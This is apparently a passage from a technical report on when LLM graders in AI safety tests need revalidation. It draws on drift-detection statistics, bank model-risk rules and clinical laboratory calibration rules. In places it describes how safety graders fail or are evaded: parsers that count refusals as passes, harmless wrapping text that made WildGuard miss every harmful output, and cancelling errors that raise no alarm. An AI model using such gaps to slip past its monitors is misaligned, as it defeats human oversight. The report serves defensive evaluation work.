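3. The method converts each gap to a number between 0 and 1, g = (grader's score − human score + 1)/2, where both scores run from 0 to 1. The baseline b is the average of g at the start.
4. A running total starts at 1. Each re-scoring multiplies it by 1 + λ(g − b), so the total tends to grow if the grader has become more generous. A second total uses 1 + λ(b − g) and tends to grow if the grader has become harsher. The stake λ may depend only on earlier results, and a cap on it keeps the totals from going negative.
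5. The grader alarm sounds when any total reaches 2R/α, where R is the number of scoring criteria and α is the accepted chance of a false alarm. With five criteria and α = 0.1, the limit is 100.
6. A separate test watches the scores of new outputs and sounds a system alarm if quality appears to fall. If the grader alarm comes first, or follows within a set number of outputs called the guard window, the verdict is that the grader changed. If only the system alarm sounds, or the grader alarm comes too late, the verdict is that the system changed.

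Suppose there is no noise, b is 0.50, and an update makes the grader 0.10 more generous, so g becomes 0.55. With λ = 1, each re-scoring multiplies the total by 1.05, so the total passes 100 after 95 re-scorings. By then the grader has scored 475 new outputs.

Li proves that an unchanged grader will set off the alarm with a probability of at most α, however long the monitoring lasts and however often someone looks. This is because each multiplier averages exactly 1 when nothing has changed, and a total of this kind has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. With five criteria there are ten totals, so the chance that any of them reaches 100 is at most 10%. Ordinary significance tests lose this protection when people repeat them. In Li's simulations, a test at the 5% level, repeated after every re-scoring, gave false alarms in 67% to 75% of the runs in which nothing changed.

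A change in the tested system can't affect the scores on the fixed set, so the method wrongly attributes a change to the grader with a probability of at most α. The probability of wrongly attributing a grader change to the system has no such limit, because the system alarm may sound first and the grader alarm may follow too late. Re-scoring more often and widening the guard window both make this mistake less likely.

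Li tested the method on two collections of human-rated text: HelpSteer2, which contains answers from AI assistants, and TL;DR, which contains summaries. To imitate a silent update, Li switched the grader from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through each run. No provider made this switch unannounced, and the two models belong to different product tiers. The new grader gave higher scores on eight of the nine criteria, by 0.02 to 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale, and very slightly lower scores on the other. With 200 labelled items and one re-scoring per five outputs, the method detected the switch in all 60 HelpSteer2 runs and in 50 of 60 TL;DR runs, typically after about 500 outputs. With 50 labelled items and one re-scoring per twenty outputs, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each collection.

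Li also gave the original grader a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores and so could set off both alarms. In half of these runs, the tested system also got worse. With a guard window of 300 outputs, the method identified the grader as changed in 110 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs and all 120 TL;DR runs. With a window of 50, it wrongly identified only the system as changed in 29 of the HelpSteer2 runs. The method never reports that both have changed, so the system may have changed even when the method identifies only the grader.

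The guarantees assume that the human labels are still right and that an unchanged grader would reproduce its baseline scores on average. A hosted model gives slightly different answers from run to run, so testers should average several runs when they set the baseline. The method also pools all topics, so it may miss a change that affects only one of them, such as questions about code.

Safety testers would need to adapt this method further, because opposite errors cancel in the average gap. Suppose half the fixed set is harmful. If sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.80 while specificity falls from 0.98 to 0.88, the extra false flags offset the extra misses, so the average gap stays at −0.04 and the method raises no alarm. Tracking harmful and harmless items separately would solve this. The fixed set is especially useful for catching a grader that has become too lenient, because a falling measured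 harm rate looks like good news and triggers no other alarm.

### Prompts, thresholds and parsers

A team can also change its grader by editing the prompt. Li's stricter prompt lowered scores by up to 0.23, about three times the largest shift from switching models. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the English marking instructions, the graders' order from harshest to most lenient changed considerably, though a Portuguese paraphrase had little effect. Teams usually edit a prompt to fix particular mistakes, and *PromptOps* warns that such fixes can cause new mistakes on cases the grader used to get right. Testers should therefore run an edited prompt on the whole stored set, including the outputs the old prompt graded correctly.

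A change to the threshold or the parser (the code that extracts a verdict from the grader's reply) takes even less work to check. If testers saved the grader's scores and full replies, they can apply the new threshold or parser to them without running the model again.

Parsers need this check because they must have a rule for unreadable replies. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of models debated a verdict. The software counted an unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A and kept no record of how often this happened. Accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points during the debates, but nobody could tell how much of the gain came from the debate rather than the parser. In a safety test, the grader model might refuse to discuss an especially harmful output, and if the parser treats that refusal as a pass, the grader will miss the output.

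### When the stored set gives the wrong answer

Rerunning a grader on old outputs may not show how well it grades new ones if the system under test now writes differently. Shen (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, first tested a grader on 292 human-labelled attempts by conventional software tools to combine conflicting code. The grader accepted none of the 111 bad attempts. Shen then used it on attempts by language models, where it accepted four of the five that failed an automatic check of the code's structure. The comparison is imperfect because Shen had asked the grader whether each attempt matched the developer's solution in meaning, and five cases are very few. Still, the test on the old outputs did not reveal these mistakes.

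Zhang and Yang measured the same problem more directly. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, 12.5% of the proposals in a small, specially chosen set changed sides of the cut-off, compared with 33% in the wider pool. The small set understated the change in this case, but overstated it with Gemma. Testers can guard against both errors by adding a modest sample of newly labelled outputs from the current system.

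Stored outputs can also leak into a grader's training data, particularly if someone has published them. The new grader may then have memorised the answers, which would make it more accurate on the stored set than on new outputs. Zhang and Yang found that Qwen 3.6 could identify 29% of the proposals in their study, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. Recognising a proposal doesn't prove that the model trained on it, and the effect on scores was uncertain, but the finding is a reason to keep safety labels private.

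The most common problem is probably that testers choose a prompt by its score on the stored set, which tends to make that score too high. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 100 harmful outputs, and each prompt has a true sensitivity of 0.90. If the prompts make independent mistakes, the best will score about 0.95 by luck alone. The team should write and choose its prompts using one part of the set and measure accuracy on a part it has not used for either.

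### When the rule changes

All of these checks assume that the labels still match the rule. If the rule has changed, as with the medical service that allows answers about drug doses, a grader that correctly follows the new rule will lose marks when scored against the old labels. Suppose the new rule allows 20 of 100 stored outputs that were labelled harmful under the old one. A perfect grader would pass those 20, so its sensitivity against the old labels would appear to be 0.80.

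Testers may not have to redo every label. If the new rule only permits more, outputs that people labelled harmless are still harmless, and people need to reread only the harmful ones, which number 100 in the earlier set of 10,000. If the new rule only forbids more, the 100 harmful labels are still correct, but any of the 9,900 harmless labels could be wrong, so people need to reread those outputs. A keyword search for the newly forbidden topic can reduce the number to reread, but it will miss some outputs. If the new rule is stricter in some ways and looser in others, people need to reread both groups.

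Testers should also check that the grader follows the new rule. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 health conversations in which researchers reversed the meaning of the grading criterion without changing the conversation or response. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. Some of the failures may come from badly written criteria, because a small language model wrote the reversed versions and the researchers only checked them informally by hand. Even so, rewriting the rule in a grader's prompt doesn't guarantee that its verdicts will change.

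People can also come to interpret the rule differently while its wording stays the same. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners grade a language model's outputs and found that grading changed the practitioners' criteria. They called this "criteria drift". Two of the practitioners at first rejected any list containing something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. One of these two also mentioned giving bad grades to outputs that didn't seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

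*RubricCraft* (2026), a work on writing grading criteria, names the 2024 study as its closest precedent. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a related effect in training, where a criterion's meaning shifts as the models that apply it change, but says that experiments have yet to confirm it properly. Testers can check human labels for drift by asking people to relabel some of the stored outputs without seeing the original labels. If the new labels differ from the old ones more often than two people normally disagree, the reference labels need redoing, even if nobody has changed the rule or the grader.

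## How banks decide when a model must be validated again

Bank regulators have spent years on the question of when a model must be validated again, and AI safety testers now face the same question about their graders. Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, how much a portfolio might lose and how much capital to hold, and they keep using those models as customers, products and the models themselves change. None of the banking rules applies to graders in AI safety tests, but testers can borrow several of them.

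### Why banks validate models

A model can harm a bank in two ways, according to the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. The model may contain an error, or the bank may use a sound model for something it doesn't fit. A model can stop fitting its use even if the bank changes nothing, because markets and customers change.

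Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2% of applicants with a certain credit score will default, based on data collected when staff checked every applicant's income. The bank then stops checking incomes to speed up lending, and 4% of new borrowers with the same score default. The same model now underestimates defaults because the borrowers with each score have changed, much as a new filter changes the harmful outputs that reach a grader. The bank may make many bad loans before the defaults show up.

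A bank has the most reason to skip validation when business is good. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that accompanied the longer document, describes validation as especially important in calm periods, when estimates of loss can become too optimistic and recent data contain few examples of trouble. If a grader has been measured only on ordinary requests, its record also contains few examples of trouble.

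The two agencies generally wanted people with no stake in the result to validate a model. They also observed that a model's users are less likely to question a result that favours them. An AI developer that wants to release a product has the same reason to question a rise in the measured harm rate more readily than a fall.

### The United States drops the annual review

The 2011 guidance, which bankers know as SR 11-7 or OCC 2011-12, contained three separate expectations about timing that people often run together:

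- Banks should review each model at least once a year, and more often if warranted. The review could simply confirm that the earlier validation still held, or it could call for more work.
- Banks should validate material changes to a model, and any redevelopment of it, before putting the new version into use.
- As good practice, banks should put every model through the full validation process at some fixed interval. The Federal Reserve and OCC didn't say how long that interval should be.

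Banks therefore had to check each year whether the old validation still held, but not necessarily to repeat it. A tester could do the same check for a grader in an afternoon by comparing the scope it was validated for with the current setup, and might not need any new labels.

The agencies didn't define "material", so each bank had to decide which changes counted. To make the decision easier, each bank was to keep an inventory of its models showing the permitted uses, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the bank expected the model to remain valid. If a variant of a model needed its own validation, the bank was to list it as a separate model. Under that rule, a grader used on two chatbots might need two entries, each with its own accuracy figure and expiry date.

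On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly replaced the 2011 guidance with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 2011 guidance and several related documents.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | No set frequency |
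| Full validation | At some fixed interval | Timing varies with the model's purpose and method, how often and how far it changes, and the available data |
| Which banks | All that the two agencies supervise, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

Under the new guidance, a model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure (how much money or business relies on its output). If a bank judges a model immaterial, it needs to do little more than track it and watch for conditions that would make it material. The guidance is not enforceable. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor model management.

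Dropping the annual figure saves work on low-risk models. Even before the change, the OCC had to clarify that it did not require small community banks to validate their models every year. But if validation is scheduled only around known changes, it will miss a provider's silent update to a hosted grader, because nobody records the change. Only a check that is due whether or not a change has been recorded will find it. A bank can still schedule such checks, but the guidance no longer sets a minimum frequency.

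The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that act with some independence) because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. A bank that used a language model as a grader would therefore have to rely on its own general risk controls. The agencies promised that "in the near future" they would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI. The request was still only planned in June 2026, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and it is unclear whether the agencies have issued it since. The FDIC has published a request that touches on AI, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes it as a consultation about examinations of banks' computer systems.

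The OCC has meanwhile gone ahead with a framework for its own examiners, announced on 4 November 2026 in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.) The OCC suggests that examiners rank AI systems by the possible consequences of failure, the amount of authority the bank has handed over, and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less. A simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

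According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary from run to run, or if new prompts, model updates or outside suppliers can change its behaviour. Most language-model graders fit this description. However, the OCC's framework creates no new duties for banks, and it is too recent for anyone to know how examiners will apply this point.

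### Small changes that add up in Britain and Canada

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 ties how often a bank revalidates a model to the model's tier. Banks assign the tiers according to how much depends on each model and how complex it is. They revalidate every model on a regular schedule, with shorter intervals for higher tiers.

The British statement also covers models that adjust themselves as new data arrive. Each adjustment may be too small to count as a material change, but after a year the model can be very different from the one the bank validated. Banks therefore have to consider how much the model has changed in total.

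The same arithmetic applies to a grader whose prompt a team keeps editing. Suppose the grader from the earlier examples starts with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, the system's true harm rate is 1%, and each edit lowers specificity by 0.2 percentage points. After the first edit, a correction based on the old figures gives a harm rate of about 1.2%, which few people would call a material error. After five edits, it gives 2.1%. A team that compares each version only with the one before will see five small changes and miss their combined effect. It should compare each version with the last one whose accuracy people fully measured.

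Canada's Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect in May 2027 and also covers AI models. Institutions must set their own criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed. If they write the criteria down beforehand, nobody can adjust them after seeing an inconvenient result. A bank can still choose lax criteria, because the guideline sets no numerical limit that would rule them out.

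### The European Union puts numbers on "material"

The European Union has gone furthest in defining a material change, at least for the credit-risk models that large banks use to calculate their capital requirements. These models produce a figure called risk-weighted exposure, which counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. A lower figure reduces the capital a bank must hold, so the bank benefits from any model change that lowers it. The bank needs its supervisor's permission before making a material change.

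Commission Delegated Regulation 529/2014 has two tests, and a change is material if it meets either of them. The first is a list of changes that always count, whatever their effect on capital. A new definition of default is on the list, for example. The second test is numerical. A change is material if it lowers risk-weighted exposure for credit risk by at least

- 1.5% of the whole banking group's total, or
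- 15% of the amount that the model in question covers.

A change below both thresholds that still lowers the model's own amount by 5% or more is not material, but the bank must notify its supervisor before making it. Changes on a second, less serious list also require advance notice. The bank can report all other changes afterwards.

Suppose a bank's risk-weighted exposure for credit risk totals €200 billion. None of the changes in the table is on either list.

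| Amount the model covers | Reduction | Share of the model's amount | Share of the bank's total | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €0.8 billion | 4% | 0.4% | Report it afterwards |
| €20 billion | €2 billion | 10% | 1% | Give notice beforehand |
| €60 billion | €3.6 billion | 6% | 1.8% | Get permission |
| €1 billion | €0.16 billion | 16% | 0.08% | Get permission |

The third change alters the model only modestly but has a large effect on the bank. The fourth hardly affects the bank but alters the model so much that the supervisor wants to review it. Either threshold alone would have missed one of these changes.

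To prevent evasion, a bank also may not split one material change into several smaller ones. If it is unsure which category a change belongs in, it must choose the stricter one.

The thresholds above come from the 2014 regulation. The European Banking Authority, which drafts technical rules for EU banks, completed a final draft of revised rules in March 2026. Its drafts have no legal force until the European Commission adopts them and the European Parliament and the Council have had time to object.

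The numerical test is easy to apply because the bank doesn't need to know which borrowers will default. It runs the old and new versions of the model on the same loans and compares the two capital figures. Testers can similarly run two graders on the same outputs and compare the share that each one flags, without any labels.

But the comparison measures the change in the result, which can differ greatly from the change in accuracy. At a harm rate of 1%, a replacement with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.977 would flag the same 2.88% of outputs as the familiar grader, even though it misses 40 of every 100 harmful outputs instead of 10. A numerical test based on flagged rates would find no change. The European list of changes that always count is useful here because it doesn't depend on the size of the visible effect. A later section discusses which changes belong on such a list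 for graders.

The European thresholds also count only reductions, because supervisors worry mainly about banks that hold too little capital. A change that raises the figure is not subject to the numerical test. A safety tester who followed the same rule, investigating only when the measured harm rate fell, would catch a grader that had become too lenient but miss one that had started raising false alarms. A developer might then spend weeks repairing a system that was working properly.

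### Banks get the truth for free

Banks can check a model by comparing its estimates with what later happens, a practice called back-testing. Suppose a model estimates the loss that a trading portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Over a year of 250 trading days, actual losses should exceed the estimate on two or three days. If they exceed it on ten, the model probably understates the risk. The comparison takes almost no extra work because the bank already records its profits and losses every day.

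Loan predictions take longer to check because a bank may wait years to learn whether a mortgage borrower will default. The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore recommended early-warning measures that start soon after a model goes into use, to supplement full back-testing. Banks also never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so the defaults they record come only from people whom the model or a member of staff approved.

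The bank in the example gets a free outcome for each of its 250 trading days. For a grader, usually no later event settles whether an output was harmful, so testers must pay someone to read each output and decide. If they buy labels for 250 randomly chosen outputs and the harm rate is 1%, they can expect only two or three harmful ones, which is far too few to measure sensitivity. People can also disagree about the labels, whereas a missed payment is a matter of record.

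Testers can buy labels on the day a change happens, while a bank has to wait to see whether its new borrowers default. Lack of data is therefore a weaker excuse for a tester than for a bank. The usual constraint on a tester is money or expert time.

### Scoring the old and new versions side by side

When a bank adjusts a model, it can run the original and adjusted versions on the same cases and compare both sets of forecasts with what happened. The Federal Reserve and OCC called this parallel outcomes analysis. They wrote that if the adjusted model does no better than the original, the bank will probably have to change it further, or even redesign it, before replacing the original.

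The method is easy to transfer to a stored labelled set. It also saves money on labelling new outputs, because people need to read only the ones on which the two graders disagree. If the graders give the same verdict on an output, they are either both right or both wrong, so that output can't be used to tell which is better.

Suppose testers run an old and a new grader on 10,000 current outputs and the two disagree on 150. People label those 150 and find 10 harmful outputs and 140 harmless ones:

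| | Old grader right | New grader right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless outputs | 54 | 86 | 140 |
| Total | 60 | 90 | 150 |

The new grader makes 30 fewer mistakes overall. It wrongly flags 32 fewer harmless outputs but misses two more harmful ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the testers use the grader for. With so few harmful outputs, the difference of two could easily be due to chance.

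If the labels are right, labeling only the 150 outputs on which the two graders disagree gives the exact difference in their accuracy on all 10,000. It doesn't give the accuracy of either grader, because both may have passed another 50 harmful outputs that nobody would have read. Testers who want to correct a flagged rate still need labels for some of the outputs on which the graders agree.

The banks' rule about switching models also needs to change for AI graders. A bank can usually keep its old model if the new one is no better. But if a provider is about to retire the model behind a grader, the tester may have to switch to a worse one. The comparison then shows how much worse the new model is.

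### Benchmarks for models that nobody can inspect

Banks also compare a model with other models, which is called benchmarking. This helps most when outcomes take a long time to appear or when the bank can't look inside the model. For example, a bank may price its trades every day with a fast model and occasionally check those prices against ones from a more accurate model that is too slow for daily use. Testers could do the same by running a cheap grader on everything and a more expensive one on a sample.

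A difference between two models' results is a reason to investigate, and either model may be wrong. Agreement is favourable evidence, but the Federal Reserve and OCC warned against being too reassured by it. The same caution applies when two graders agree.

A bank that buys a model from a supplier remains responsible for validating its own use of it. The supplier may keep the code secret, so the bank has to rely more on benchmarks and sensitivity analysis, which means making small changes to the inputs and seeing how much the results change. A large change in the results after a trivial change to the inputs suggests that the model is unstable. Testers can try this on a hosted grader by rewording outputs without altering their harmful content, as Eiras and colleagues did when they turned answers into stories. Testers need people only to confirm that the rewording left the harm unchanged. The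 2011 guidance also asked banks to plan for a supplier withdrawing its model.

### What overrides reveal

Sometimes an employee overrules a model, for instance by approving a loan that the model would refuse. The Federal Reserve and OCC asked banks to record these overrides, find out the reasons for them and track how they turned out. If staff overrule a model often, or if their decisions consistently turn out better than the model's, it probably needs revision. (The agencies mention neither overrides nor parallel outcomes analysis in the 2026 guidance, but banks remain free to use both.)

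Many AI developers already have people review the outputs that a grader flags. A flag that a reviewer overturns is called an override. Reviewers' decisions are the closest thing a tester has to the outcomes a bank gets without extra work, but they need to be interpreted carefully. The table shows what reviewers would find among 10,000 outputs if they checked every flag and made no mistakes. The baseline is the usual grader and a harm rate of 1%.

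| What has changed | Flags | Flags overturned | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 288 | 198 | 69% |
| Specificity falls from 0.98 to 0.97 | 387 | 297 | 77% |
| The harm rate doubles to 2% | 376 | 196 | 52% |
| Sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.80 | 278 | 198 | 71% |

A bank would judge that a model with an override rate of 69% had failed. In AI safety testing, a grader with 98% specificity should produce that rate when harm is rare. Testers should therefore compare the observed override rate with the expected rate, not with zero.

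The override rate can also show whether a rise in flags comes from a one-point fall in specificity or a doubling of real harm, which a count of flags alone can't distinguish. Reviewers overturn a larger share of flags if specificity has fallen and a smaller share if harm has risen.

A loss of sensitivity barely changes the share of flags that reviewers overturn, because nobody reviews the outputs that the grader passes. The share rises by only two points when the grader misses 20 harmful outputs instead of 10. A bank has the same problem with rejected applicants. The 90 flags that reviewers uphold in the first row show that at least 0.9% of outputs are harmful, but they don't set an upper limit.

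Banks can later check whether an override was right by seeing whether the borrower repays. Testers have no such outcome to check their reviewers against, but they can ask a second person to judge some of the overturned flags without seeing the first decision. This is worth doing if reviewers work quickly or have come to expect that most flags are false.

### Using a model before its validation is complete

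A bank sometimes needs a model before its validation is finished. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC allowed banks to use such a model if the data needed for validation didn't exist yet, provided they recorded the gap, told the people relying on the results and added other controls to make up for the uncertainty. The staff who control model risk could also grant temporary exceptions, subject to measures such as a deadline for finishing the validation and limits on the model's use in the meantime. If validation had already found serious faults, the bank had to stop using the model or restrict it very tightly until they were fixed.

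The 2026 guidance is looser. The Federal Reserve gives "an urgent business need" as one reason a bank might use a model early, and suggests limits on use or closer monitoring as possible controls. It doesn't mention a deadline, so a temporary exception can easily become permanent, since the model is already in use and the people who wanted it have what they need.

Safety testers will often be in this position. Suppose a developer replaces the tested model a week before release, and expert labels for the new model's outputs will take three weeks. Under the 2011 conditions, the testers could still report a harm rate but would have to say that the grader's accuracy on the new model was unknown. The developer might release the product to a small group of users first, have people read every flagged output, and set a deadline for the labels.

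Banks also use cautious margins as a control, but these can fail without anyone noticing. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that an assumption that is conservative at first may not stay so, and asked banks to support any claim that a figure errs on the safe side. The same problem can arise when testers report the raw flagged rate while they wait for labels. With the usual grader, that rate overstates harm when harm is rare, but a new grader can make it too low. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a grader with a specificity of 0.998 and a sensitivity of 0.60 would flag only 0.8% of all outputs.

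## How clinical laboratories recheck their tests

A hospital laboratory seldom learns whether a blood test result was right, because nobody measures the same sample again by a perfect method. Laboratories therefore check their tests on samples whose contents they already know, much as AI safety testers check graders on labelled outputs. US regulations list the events after which a laboratory must do this.

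### Assays, reagents and controls

An assay is a procedure that detects or measures a substance in a sample. One common assay measures creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. The laboratory mixes some of the patient's blood with reagents, chemicals that react with the creatinine, and an instrument converts the strength of the reaction into a concentration. Manufacturers make reagents in batches called lots, and two lots of the same product can behave differently.

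*Calibration and Calibration Verification*, a brochure from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees US laboratories, distinguishes between the two procedures in its title. Calibration means testing and adjusting an instrument so that its readings match known concentrations. Calibration verification means running samples of known concentration, in the same way as patients' samples, to check whether the calibration still holds. For an automated grader, calibration corresponds to recalibration, and calibration verification corresponds to a small revalidation.

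A control sample also has a known result. Staff run it alongside patients' samples, usually every day, to catch sudden failures.

### The six-month rule

The rule on calibration verification is section 493.1255 of title 42 of the federal regulations. According to eCFR's *§ 493.1255 Standard*, part of the government's online edition of those regulations, a laboratory must verify calibration at least once every six months, and also whenever one of the following happens:

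- The laboratory makes a complete change of reagents for a procedure.
- Someone carries out major preventive maintenance, or replaces a critical part that may influence the results.
- Control results show an unusual trend or fall outside the laboratory's limits, and staff can't find and correct the cause by other means.
- The laboratory's own schedule calls for more frequent checks.

A laboratory can skip the check after a reagent change if it can show that new lots don't affect the range it uses to report patients' results and don't adversely affect its control values. CMS's *State Operations Manual Appendix C* (2025) tells inspectors to ask what data the laboratory has to support the exemption. A team that skips revalidation after a grader update could likewise keep the data that justified skipping it.

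Each verification must cover at least three values, including one at or near zero, one in the middle of the range and one near the top. An instrument can be accurate at high concentrations and badly wrong at low ones, so testing a single known sample could miss the fault.

But the regulation sets no pass mark. Westgard (2016), in *Calibration Verification Criteria for Acceptable Performance*, writes that "the laboratory is free to do whatever it wants" and suggests borrowing the limits that regulators use when they send laboratories samples to test. For glucose, those limits allowed an error of 10% either way at higher concentrations. If a verification fails, the laboratory must recalibrate, and if that doesn't fix the problem, it must take corrective action and record it.

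The rule requires rechecks both on a fixed schedule and after listed events, a combination the 2026 guidance for US banks no longer uses. Rechecking a grader every six months would limit how long an unannounced update could go unnoticed.

### Why the rule doesn't fit most graders

Most graders give a yes-or-no verdict. The inspection guidance exempts "tests that are considered non-quantitative" from calibration verification, but it doesn't mention yes-or-no tests. Oddly, its two examples are blood-clotting tests, which do produce a number, the clotting time in seconds. Users of a yes-or-no test could hardly follow the rule anyway, because a result of "positive" or "negative" gives no concentration to check at the bottom, middle and top of a range.

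The six-month interval is therefore a poor precedent for a yes-or-no grader. A grader that scores severity from 1 to 10 is closer to a creatinine assay, and testers could check it on mild, moderate and severe outputs. The comparison is still imperfect, because a laboratory can buy a solution with a known amount of creatinine, while testers must rely on human judgement to decide the "true" severity of an output.

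Two neighbouring rules fit better because they explicitly cover qualitative tests, which report whether something is present. One is about measuring accuracy before first use, and the other is about routine controls.

### Measuring accuracy before first use

Under section 493.1253, reproduced in eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, how much a laboratory must check depends on where the test came from. If it buys a test that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared or approved and uses it unchanged, it must show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and range. It must also check that the manufacturer's "normal" values suit its own patients. If the laboratory modifies the test or develops its own, it must establish these figures itself and measure more, including which other substances interfere with the result.

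A grader whose prompt the testers wrote is like a test developed in-house. Even a published safety classifier would not qualify for the lighter treatment, because no regulator has reviewed its accuracy claims. In the experiment by Eiras and colleagues, harmless text made WildGuard miss every harmful output. That text would count as an interfering substance.

The inspection guidance is more useful to testers than the regulation itself, because it lists changes that turn an approved test into a modified one. Three of them have close counterparts in grading:

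- *A different cutoff.* If a laboratory changes the level at which a result counts as positive, it must establish the test's performance again. A grader's threshold does the same job.
- *A different kind of sample.* A test that works on plasma (the liquid part of blood) may fail on urine. Similarly, a grader that people validated on one model's outputs may fail on another's.
- *A different purpose.* A laboratory might use a screening test, which picks out people for further tests, to make a diagnosis. A team does something similar if it built a grader to choose outputs for human review and then uses its verdicts to estimate a harm rate for a safety case.

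In the last two cases, the instrument and its reagents can stay the same. A laboratory that receives a temporary replacement instrument of the same make and model must also verify the replacement's performance, even though the method has not changed. The equivalent for an automated grader is the same model served by a different provider.

For qualitative tests, the guidance suggests running known positive and known negative samples to see whether the expected results appear, but it doesn't specify how many. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) covers tests with two possible results in much more detail in its standard EP12, last revised in 2023.

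Under EP12, a laboratory can report sensitivity and specificity if it knows which patients truly have the condition. If it can only compare the new test with an older one, it should report "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" instead, because the older test may also be wrong. Testers of automated graders often blur this distinction. When they compare a new grader with the old one without labels, they are measuring agreement and should report it as agreement.

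The standard also covers samples near the cutoff, which may test positive on one run and negative on the next. Laboratories test such samples repeatedly to find the range of concentrations over which results are inconsistent. Testers could similarly rerun a grader several times on borderline outputs to see how often its verdicts change. If they change on many of these outputs, the grader will give a different harm rate each time, even if nobody has updated it.

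### Controls on every day of testing

Section 493.1256 requires a laboratory to run controls at least once on each day that it tests patients' samples. A qualitative test needs one positive and one negative control. Staff must test controls the same way they test patients' samples, and the laboratory can't report patients' results until the control results are acceptable. After a complete change of reagents, major preventive maintenance or the replacement of a critical part, staff must run controls again before they resume testing. For many tests, a laboratory can set a different routine if it assesses the risks and supports its choice with its own data, rather than the manufacturer's data alone.

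A stored labelled set can easily supply controls for a grader. One harmful and one harmless output would reveal a complete breakdown, such as a parser that passes everything, but little else. Suppose sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.80 because the grader now misses one in nine of the harmful outputs it used to catch. A randomly chosen control that the grader used to flag then has an 11% chance of being missed. With 20 such controls, the chance that at least one verdict changes is about 91%. A fall in specificity from 0.98 to 0.97 is harder to detect. Testing 20 harmless controls that the grader used to pass would reveal it only about 19% of the time.

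Under the rule, a laboratory that uses calibration material as a control must take it from a different lot than the material used to set the cutoff. Likewise, testers shouldn't choose a grader's threshold on outputs that they will later use as controls.

Some tests copy genetic material until there is enough to detect, but substances in a patient's sample can block the copying. If such blocking is a significant cause of false negatives, the laboratory must add a control that detects it. As a similar control, a safety tester might include a harmful output surrounded by reassuring text, or one so extreme that the grader model may refuse to discuss it.

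According to CMS, checks on an instrument's electronics don't count as controls, because they test only part of the process. Similarly, confirming that a grader's server responds and that the parser can read the reply tests only part of the grading process.

### Comparing a new reagent lot with the old one

When a new lot arrives, a careful laboratory tests the same patients' samples with the old and new lots and compares the results. This resembles the banks' side-by-side comparison, except that the laboratory has no outcomes to show which lot is right, so it uses the old lot as the reference.

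Laboratories have disagreed widely about how many samples this takes. ADLM, a professional association for laboratory medicine, describes practices that range from three or four samples per lot to between 20 and 40. CLSI's standard EP26 replaces such habits with a calculation. Its second edition, Johansen and Bachmann's *User Evaluation of Acceptability of a Reagent Lot Change* (2022), sets out a procedure that uses patients' samples to detect changes large enough to matter clinically. In outline, a laboratory does the following:

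1. It picks the concentrations at which doctors make decisions, such as the level that separates a normal result from a worrying one.
2. For each concentration, it sets the critical difference, which is the smallest shift between lots that it would not accept.
3. It looks up how many samples it needs, given the critical difference, the test's ordinary variation and the chance it wants of detecting a shift of that size (the "power").
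4. It tests the samples with both lots and averages the differences.
5. It rejects the new lot if the average exceeds a limit, which is somewhat smaller than the critical difference.

Rechecking a precise test takes very few samples. *Sample size, power and effect size revisited* gives an example for glucose in which the critical difference at the highest concentration was nearly seven times the variation between repeated measurements, so one sample was enough for a power above 0.9.

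*Research and discussion on the evaluation scheme of reagent lot‐to‐lot differences* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied the first edition of EP26 to 16 assays in a Chinese laboratory. At a power of 0.80, each assay needed 3 to 12 samples. The assay for the hormone progesterone needed 12, three at a low concentration and nine at a high one of 29.8 nanograms per millilitre. At the high concentration, the critical difference was about 4.3 nanograms per millilitre, and the laboratory would reject a new lot if the average difference between lots across the nine samples exceeded 3.02.

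Tao and colleagues calculated the critical difference from each assay's ordinary variation rather than from what doctors need, so noisier assays got wider limits. For low concentrations of progesterone, the limit rose from 0.04 to 0.09, although a separate calculation from past patients' results suggested 0.06. A tester who set limits this way would allow the largest changes in the least consistent grader.

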